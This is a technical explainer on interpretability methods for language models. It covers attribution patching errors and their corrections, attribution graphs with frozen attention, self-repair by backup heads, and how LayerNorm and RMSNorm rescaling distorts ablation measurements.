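In the top row, the head starts with 99.97% of its attention on the token. The patch moves almost all of that attention elsewhere, but the gradient at the starting point is so small that the estimated effect is about 260 times too low. The reverse patch has a true effect of the same size, and the gradient overestimates it by a fifth. Attribution patching can therefore miss a key in noising and find it in denoising. In models that squeeze attention scores into a fixed range before the softmax, the gradient also depends on the slope of the squeezing function.

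Kramár and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" and took the replacement activations from the same prompt with "Beijing" in place of "Barcelona". Many of the important components that attribution patching ranked too low were keys and queries whose patches changed the attention weights substantially.

Their improved method, AtP\*, computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. For a query it works as follows:

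1. Run both prompts, and save the queries from the corrupted run and the keys and attention weights from the clean run.
2. Recompute the attention weights from the corrupted query and the clean keys.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

In the top row of the table, step 3 would use the true change of −0.880. Keys take more work because each key affects the attention weights at its own position and every later one. The naive method takes computation proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found one that needs only the square. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. Everything after the attention weights is still a straight-line approximation.

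### Effects that cancel

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effects through later layers. Suppose the direct effect on the logit difference is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

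To break up such cancellations, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. An indirect effect that passes through the blocked layer disappears from that estimate and can no longer cancel the direct effect. A model with $L$ layers needs $L$ additional backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

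The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that cancellation is to blame. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B whose rankings improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation also tends to vary from prompt to prompt, so the additional passes are less useful when averaging over many prompts. For a single pair of prompts, the researchers recommend both corrections. For many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

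Kramár and colleagues tested each method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the runs it needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. This measures how well a method ranks components, but gives little information about how accurately it estimates the sizes of their effects. Ranking suits the way people use attribution patching, because they check the highest-ranked components with real patches and can miss important ones that were ranked too low. To estimate what a search has missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and compute a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

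### Correcting for curvature

AtP\* treats the softmax next to the patched key or query exactly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from further away, in the rest of the network, and correct for it by adding the second-order term to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

HVP stands for Hessian-vector product. The full Hessian is far too large to compute, but the formula needs only its product with $\delta$. The software computes the gradient $g$, differentiates the single number $g\cdot\delta$ to get $H\delta$, and then takes the dot product with $\delta$. This took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M.

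One such correction would do little for a saturated softmax, because the curvature at the starting point is also close to zero. In the top row of the table above, it moves the estimate only from −0.003 to −0.020, while the true change is −0.880. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that divides the change into $K$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at each. With five steps, the estimate in this example becomes −0.95. In theory, the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

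The models tested were GPT-2 small, two Pythia models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the median relative error for different kinds of activation, with the one-step correction in the last column.

| Activation | Model | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
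| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Output of a whole MLP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
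| | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The correction also changes which heads a search finds. On the names task in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while the corrected estimate of 0.404 moved it up to 12th. The overall ranking barely changed, so the correction mainly helps with heads near the researcher's cut-off for keeping a head.

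The amount of computation the correction needs is less clear than its accuracy. Zhang and Wang describe extracting the corrections for all components from one pair of backward passes. But a product taken with all the changes at once gives component $i$ the sum $\sum_j \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with every other component's change. The formula needs only the term with $j=i$, and computing that exactly requires separate passes for each component. This matters for their claim that the correction is practical at 8 billion parameters, while integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. On nine tasks in smaller models, where they counted the same number of backward passes per head for both methods, the five-step correction tied with integrated gradients on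 seven and did better on two.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang base their claim about the rest of the network on comparing two curvatures for a neuron with input $z$ and activation function $f$. The local curvature is $f''(z)$, and the whole-network curvature is the second derivative of the output measure with respect to $z$. In three model families, the two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based on $f''(z)$ alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

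The comparison is weaker than it looks. With $a=f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(a)\,f''(z) + M''(a)\,f'(z)^2 .$$

The neuron's own curvature, $f''(z)$, is multiplied by $M'(a)$, which is how strongly the output depends on that neuron and varies between neurons. Correlating the left side with $f''(z)$ alone omits this factor, so the correlation could be near zero even if the first term on the right caused most of the error.

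Measurements by Kramár and colleagues suggest that most of the error in attribution patching a neuron comes from the neuron's own activation function. As they note, patching a neuron before or after this function is the same intervention, and only the gradient estimate differs. In Pythia-410M the median error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it, and in Pythia-2.8B it was 35.4% and 6.2%. An experimenter can avoid this part of the error by taking the gradient after the function. A head's output, by contrast, goes straight into the residual stream, so all of its error must come from later normalisation layers, attention, MLPs and, for some measures, the final softmax.

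A patch changes both the vector entering later normalisation layers and the scale those layers divide it by. Nanda recommends treating the scale as a constant during the backward pass when patching large activations. Kramár and colleagues expect this to help most for the residual stream, though they didn't test it. Removing LayerNorm from a model does not make attribution patching more accurate.

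### Knowing which estimates to distrust

The second-order term also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of that term relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score near 0 means that curvature hardly matters, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Head 4.11 scored 1.32. The proposed workflow is to run attribution patching on every component, compute the scores, and correct only the components above a threshold. On the names task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head, with 28% of the compute.

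In 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. The score performed much better after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects. Components with tiny effects produce large relative errors that rarely matter.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found patterns in the errors that can help correct the estimates with less computation. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Within a single prompt, the errors of many components tended to have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, runs exact activation patching on a small sample of components spread across the range of estimates, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimate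 for every component it doesn't patch. It uses its remaining patching runs on the components with the largest estimates.

With 256 real patches per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error for neurons by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The median error has to come from a representative sample. Taking it from the components with the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

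Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so the average errors measured for heads on some prompts can be used to correct estimates on others. For factual questions, this cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the names task, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction learned on one task and model therefore needs checking before it is used on another.

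### Does the design of the model predict the error?

Zhang and Wang's models differ in activation functions, normalisation and attention, so comparing the results might show whether any design feature makes attribution patching less accurate. The next table gives the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects in the model. In the "greater-than" task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year.

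| Model | Activation function | Names | Greater-than | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GeLU | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | GeLU | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SwiGLU | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SwiGLU | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GeGLU | 16.5% | – | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GeGLU | – | – | 60.8% |

The table omits the paper's 7.4% figure for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task because, according to a note in the paper, Gemma's tokeniser splits the two-digit numbers, which makes the task unusable.

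The task affects the error more than the model does. Errors on names were 15% to 22% in five quite different models, and errors on facts were 42% to 69%. The older GeLU models look somewhat worse here, but in the earlier table, which covers all heads, GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M had lower errors than Qwen and Gemma. The type of corruption can matter as much as the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error for heads was 7.4% when one token was replaced at random, 16.1% when activations were taken from another prompt, and 18.3% when activations were set to zero.

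How much the correction helps also varies. Five steps cut the error on names from 19.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, but on facts only from 53.2% to 48.7%. On names in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the patches were too large for the second-order formula, and five steps reduced it to 18.0%. Large errors on facts also remained under integrated gradients, which with ten steps still left errors of 32% to 64% in the three smaller models where the researchers tried it.

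Only one result links the error to a design feature, and only loosely. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$, the rate at which curvature changes, for heads in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 it fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as expected if fewer later layers mean less curvature. In Gemma it was about the same throughout, with medians between 0.0001 and 0.0009. Zhang and Wang suggest that Gemma's grouped-query attention and gated MLPs spread the nonlinearity more evenly over the layers. But the two models also differ in depth, normalisation and training, and they describe their results across architectures as practical generalisation, not a controlled comparison. On present evidence, the best predictors of error are the kind of activation, the size of the change and the task.

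### Attribution graphs

Another way to deal with a network's nonlinear parts is to hold them fixed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this to build attribution graphs, which show how a model's internal steps lead from a prompt to one output token. Most of the nodes are features, units that researchers train to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word that forms part of an acronym.

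To build the frozen model, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the MLPs using features of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then run the original model on the prompt and freeze every attention pattern and normalisation scale at its value from that run. Finally, they add the transcoder's errors as fixed terms, so that the frozen model exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt.

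With the pattern $A$ and the scale $c_p$ fixed, the output of an attention head at position $q$ is

$$\sum_p A_{qp}\, W_O W_V\, \frac{x_p}{c_p},$$

which is linear in the residual stream $x$. Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The MLPs no longer introduce nonlinearity between features, because the transcoder's features have replaced them. The input to any feature $t$ is therefore a plain sum over earlier nodes $s$:

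$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier node and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all the linear routes between the two. Each term is one edge of the graph. Like attribution patching, this multiplies an activation by a gradient, but the direct effects between features have no second-order error, because nothing between them curves. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold for becoming active.

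Anthropic's 18-layer test model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Graphs for even short prompts can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Anthropic has released open-source tools for making these graphs and applied them to Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

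The edges are exact for the frozen model, which differs from the original. Without error terms or freezing, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, all of which the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The error terms make the outputs match on a given prompt without explaining the difference, and the frozen model may reach the same output by a different mechanism. To check, the researchers changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graph's predictions. These agreed qualitatively in most cases, with some deviations.

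### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns removes the saturation problem, but it also leaves out any influence on where heads attend. A graph built this way shows what a head copied from one token to another, but not why it attended to the first token. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend.

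For many prompts, the main thing to explain is why a head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. This edge is accurate but unhelpful, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

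Their remedy uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the stream at the query position and the stream at the key position. If each stream is a sum of features, with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j ,$$

plus terms for biases and for the part of the stream that the features miss. Here $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the largest terms show the relevant heads searching for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Reducing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on the "Sally" token, only where those heads compute their keys, made the model guess common aunt names instead. Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal that published both Anthropic papers, has also used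 this decomposition to study a head that attends from "gleam" back to the end of a line that finishes with "dream".

The decomposition explains attention scores but not attention weights. Softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position, so a head may attend to a word because its score is high or because the others are low, and the researchers still have to look for the second case by hand. If a model normalises the residual stream before computing queries and keys, they have to approximate that step as linear. With rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys, the score also depends on positional information that isn't in the residual stream.

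Kamath and colleagues wanted to measure how much each head contributes to each edge, but the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore placed features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that edges passing through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

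The interventions on "Aunt Sally" had to alter 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts attending to it.

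## Compensation by later layers

The takeover that Kamath and colleagues suspect in the "Aunt Sally" example would be a case of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for the removal or patching of an earlier one.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference. The experimenter swaps in the head's output from an unrelated prompt, which adds roughly nothing, and the logit difference falls by only 0.8. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the model's output minus the change in the component's own contribution:

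$$\text{self-repair} = -0.8 - (-2.0) = 1.2 .$$

Later components compensated for 1.2 of the 2.0 that this head adds, or 60%, so ablating it had a net effect of only 0.8. A sweep that ranks heads by ablation effect would put it below a head that adds only 1.0 but whose loss is not compensated.

### Direct and total effect

The 2.0 is the head's direct effect. To measure it, the experimenter changes the head's output from $h$ to $h'$ and holds every other component at its clean value, so that the change reaches the logits only along the residual stream:

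$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{(h'-h)\cdot(u_{\text{right}}-u_{\text{wrong}})}{S}.$$

The $u$ vectors are the two answers' directions in the unembedding matrix, and $S$ is the final normalisation scale from the clean run. The 0.8 is the total effect, which an ordinary patch measures by letting everything after the head recompute. The indirect effect is the difference between the total and direct effects.

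A gap between a component's direct and total effects can arise without repair by later layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that early layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they work through later layers. Removing a helpful head can also make later components perform worse, so the output falls by more than the direct effect. The gap is a net figure, so damage in one place can cancel repair in another.

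### Backup heads and suppressing heads

The backup heads in the names task were the first known case of self-repair. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then used path patching on the damaged model to choose the eight heads with the strongest direct influence as the backups. Four of these behave much like the original name movers. Two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first mention of the wrong name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

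Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and got a slightly larger fall, from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The two negative heads also contribute to the compensation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. In the names task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads suppress that prediction. When the name movers are removed, there is less to suppress,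 so the negative heads lower the logit of "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues found that this accounted for 39% of the total improvement in later heads' contributions after the removal.

Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, and more when the name movers are removed. They seem to respond to something other than the predicted name itself. When McDougall and colleagues kept the predicted name's direction from changing in the backup heads' queries, most of the heads responded about as much as before.

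### From one layer to single heads

McGrath and colleagues tested whether later layers also compensate in models other than GPT-2. They gave Chinchilla 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of each attention or MLP layer in turn, at the final token, with its output on 15 other prompts. They then compared every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the replacement. In their examples, replacing one attention layer's output increased the direct effect of a later attention layer, which they called the Hydra effect.

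Like the negative heads in the names task, late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that answer was removed. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

Rushing and Nanda studied compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, across a million tokens, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. For many heads in the later layers, the model partly compensated for the replacement on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model's output improved after the replacement.

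A few neurons often did much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron in the final MLP layer that contributed most to the repair compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested. But different neurons do the repair on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of tokens, so an experimenter cannot identify the repairing neurons once and freeze the same ones for every input.

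### How much comes from normalisation

Some repair needs no later head or MLP. The final normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a scale proportional to the stream's length. A head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream. The layer then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. For a head with nothing after it except this layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

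$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, a gap of 10 logits between two tokens widens by 0.2. The typical gap of 3.56 in the names task would widen by only 0.07.

How often ablating a head shrinks the LayerNorm scale depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, the scale shrank on 91% of those tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, 99% when it was replaced with its average, and 100% when it was set to zero. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

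In their list of key findings, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. However, they measured the repair from normalisation as a share of the head's direct effect, not as a share of self-repair. They also capped this share between 0 and 100% on each token, to control extreme values, and used only the top 2% of tokens. They describe the number as a directional metric, and it is good evidence that normalisation contributes to self-repair but a poor estimate of how much.

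Later work on specific tasks attributed a smaller share of the compensation to normalisation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scales at their clean values, the backup heads in the names task kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the share at no more than 4.5% in a true-or-false task. But they replaced a neuron's signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing the signal does, so their figure does not contradict the one from ordinary text.

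### Dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that zeroes random values so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. The idea is reasonable, since the earlier paper *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) reports that translation models coped better with missing heads when whole heads had been dropped during training.

Dropout cannot be the whole cause of compensation, because Chinchilla was trained without it and still shows the Hydra effect. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in them. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2. Dropout is only one possible reason for that difference, because GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Pythia uses separate ones.

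*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction instead. The two exceptions to the cancelling pattern were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, the families that they link to dropout. If dropout has an effect here, it reduces this kind of correction. They did not train matched models with and without dropout, so the link remains a guess.

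### Redundancy in an additive stream

The residual stream makes redundancy easy because heads add their outputs to it without erasing anything, so the information one head used is still available to later heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers improve on the current prediction, and that a later head will do a task if earlier heads have not already done it. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name mover heads normally read, the backup heads began copying names. Later layers did not seem to compensate for some heads, such as induction heads, though the evidence for this is anecdotal.

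An additive residual stream allows redundancy but does not determine how much a model will have. Patrawala and colleagues compared checkpoints of OLMo 7B, which all share the same architecture. The model's layers showed no consistent cancelling after 5% of training, but they did show it after 21%.

The amount of compensation also differs between trained models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on questions about pictures that conflict with their general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads favour the general-knowledge answer. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the answer, removing any one of them alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head produced 60.3% of the group's effect. The two models also differ in size and training, so this comparison cannot establish the paper's claim that redundancy depends on architecture.

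The effect of removing a single neuron also varies widely within one study. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that support the use of "an" before a vowel. The experimenters removed nearly all other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then measured the KL divergence between the resulting output and the intact model's. It was 0.06 with all six neurons present, 0.06 to 0.07 with any one missing, and 4.56 with all six missing. In another group, which copies text from the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

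### Repair or standing opposition

Removing a head can leave the output unchanged either because a later component starts compensating or because that component was already cancelling the head's effect. McGrath and colleagues give a toy version of each. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component under test, $u$ is its normal value, and $f$ is the later component's contribution. In the case they call erasure, $f=-x$, so the output is always zero and $x$ never has any net effect. In the case they call self-repair, $f$ is zero when $x$ has its normal value and becomes $u$ when $x$ is removed, so the output stays at $u$.

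In the opening example, if later components were already subtracting 1.2 in the clean run, the head's net contribution to the answer was 0.8 and the ablation measured it correctly. If a backup added 1.2 only after the head was removed, the head had been supplying the full 2.0. Both cases produce the same two numbers, so the experimenter has to look at what the later components do in the clean run to tell them apart.

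Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition is there all along. They gave four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value ($\lambda=1$), through the midpoint between the pair's two values ($\lambda=0$), to the value from the other statement ($\lambda=-1$). At each step they measured how much a later neuron or direction $r$ contributed to the right answer. The results lay close to a straight line:

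$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

If a component only switched on after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the direction contributed more as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

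The same law held for seven of the ten later heads they could test in the names task, all with negative slopes. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that backups attend less to a name while the name movers copy it. But a component can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the clean run, and the backups were already contributing 0.57 in the right direction. Ahmad and colleagues claim a single explanation for self-repair. Their evidence supports a gradual response over a gradual range, in one true-or-false task and one circuit, for directions they chose mostly because the directions' output relates to words for truth and falsehood. It doesn't show how much of the noisy repair on ordinary text works this way.

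### Measuring around the repair

The easiest response to compensation is to report direct and total effects side by side. A large gap between them is a sign that an ablation score may be misleading, but it does not show which components are responsible. For early heads, the gap mostly reflects their normal influence on the output through later layers.

Freezing later components at their clean outputs stops them from compensating. Freezing everything recovers the head's direct effect but discards its useful effects through other components. Freezing only the suspected backups is more informative. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups, the logit difference fell by 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond, so the backups had offset about two-thirds of the loss. Their direct contribution had grown by 1.11, nearly twice the 0.57 they offset,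 so other components probably adjusted again once the backups were frozen. Freezing only the normalisation scale prevents compensation through normalisation and leaves other compensation in place. Rushing and Nanda recommend this, or path patching, and advise against zero ablation.

Paired ablation can find a backup head that does nothing in the clean run. Gradients and single ablations may miss such a head because it can look identical to an irrelevant one there. But there are many combinations to test, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues start from a known set of important heads and measure how much ablating that set increases the effect of ablating each other head, which takes only two ablations per candidate.

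When given the three name movers as the known set, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. Starting from other sets of three heads that did similar damage when ablated, the method scored 40%, worse than chance. In other circuits, its scores agreed only weakly with measured repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. In all eight other models tested, the heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method also requires knowing the main heads in advance, and an ordinary ablation sweep may have ranked those too low.

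## Normalisation layers

When a patch changes the norm of the residual stream, the final normalisation layer rescales everything else in the stream, which causes part of self-repair. The same rescaling happens wherever a layer reads the stream. GPT-2 small has 25 normalisation layers, one before each of its 24 attention and MLP layers and one before the unembedding, so a patch to one early head changes the scale at which almost every later component reads its input.

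### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Let $x$ be the stream at one token position, with $d$ entries. The two common normalisation layers are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon},$$

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{r}\odot\gamma,\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2+\epsilon}.$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both layers treat each token position separately, so a patch at one position doesn't change the scale at other positions until attention carries its effect there. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. Most newer language models use RMSNorm, including the Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 models that *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) examines.

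Most of this arithmetic can disappear into the weights. The layer that reads the normalised vector multiplies it by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Subtracting the mean is itself a matrix multiplication, so

$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)+b=\underbrace{W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big)}_{W'}\,\frac{x}{\sigma}+\underbrace{(W\beta+b)}_{b'} .$$

TransformerLens can do this folding when it loads a model, without changing the model's output. Afterwards the two kinds of layer are nearly the same, since each divides the stream by one number. For this reason, Heimersheim (2024) treats them as equivalent in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*.

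The division cannot go into $W'$, because weights are the same for every input and $\sigma$ is not. The division also does not split over a sum. If the stream is $a+b$, the normalised stream is $a/\sigma(a+b)+b/\sigma(a+b)$, so each term depends on both $a$ and $b$.

### One patch, every contribution rescaled

In this example, the stream has four entries and passes through an RMSNorm layer with no learned gain left to fold into later weights. Component A writes $(6,0,0,0)$ and component B writes $(0,8,0,0)$, so the stream has length 10 and its RMS is $r=10/\sqrt4=5$. The logit difference is the sum of the first two normalised entries. The table shows the effect of patching A while leaving B's output unchanged.

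| A writes | Scale $r$ | A's contribution | B's contribution | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (original) | 5 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.80 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 8.5 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 2.71 |

Removing A lowers the logit difference by only 0.8, although A was contributing 1.2, because B's contribution grows by 0.4. In the last row, A's push toward the right answer is two and a half times as strong, but the logit difference falls slightly. An experimenter who saw only the first and last columns might conclude that A is irrelevant to the answer.

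The usual workaround is to record the scale $r$ in the original run and treat it as a constant. Each contribution is then a number that no other component can alter. With the scale frozen at 5, the predicted logit difference in the example is 1.6 without A and 4.6 with the larger A. Freezing the scale reproduces the original run exactly, so its predictions can be wrong only for changes to that run.

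Freezing the scale is common. McDougall and colleagues did so in their study of copy suppression, attribution graphs depend on it, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still treats the scale as a constant when it computes gradients. Heimersheim notes that the scale varies little between texts, except at the first token and at the markers that separate documents, which is one reason to expect freezing it to work.

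### How large the error is

Direct logit attribution uses the frozen scale, so it leaves out the rescaling of everything else that causes self-repair through normalisation. The error depends on how much everything else contributes, so it is serious for small components. For example, if a head contributes 0.05, the rest of the stream contributes 10, and removing the head shrinks the scale by 0.5%, the rest's contribution grows by about 0.05, which is as large as the head's own contribution.

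Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They let the final LayerNorm scale change when computing the direct effect. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Work on self-repair often keeps the scale at its original value in the direct effect too, and would then find no discrepancy.

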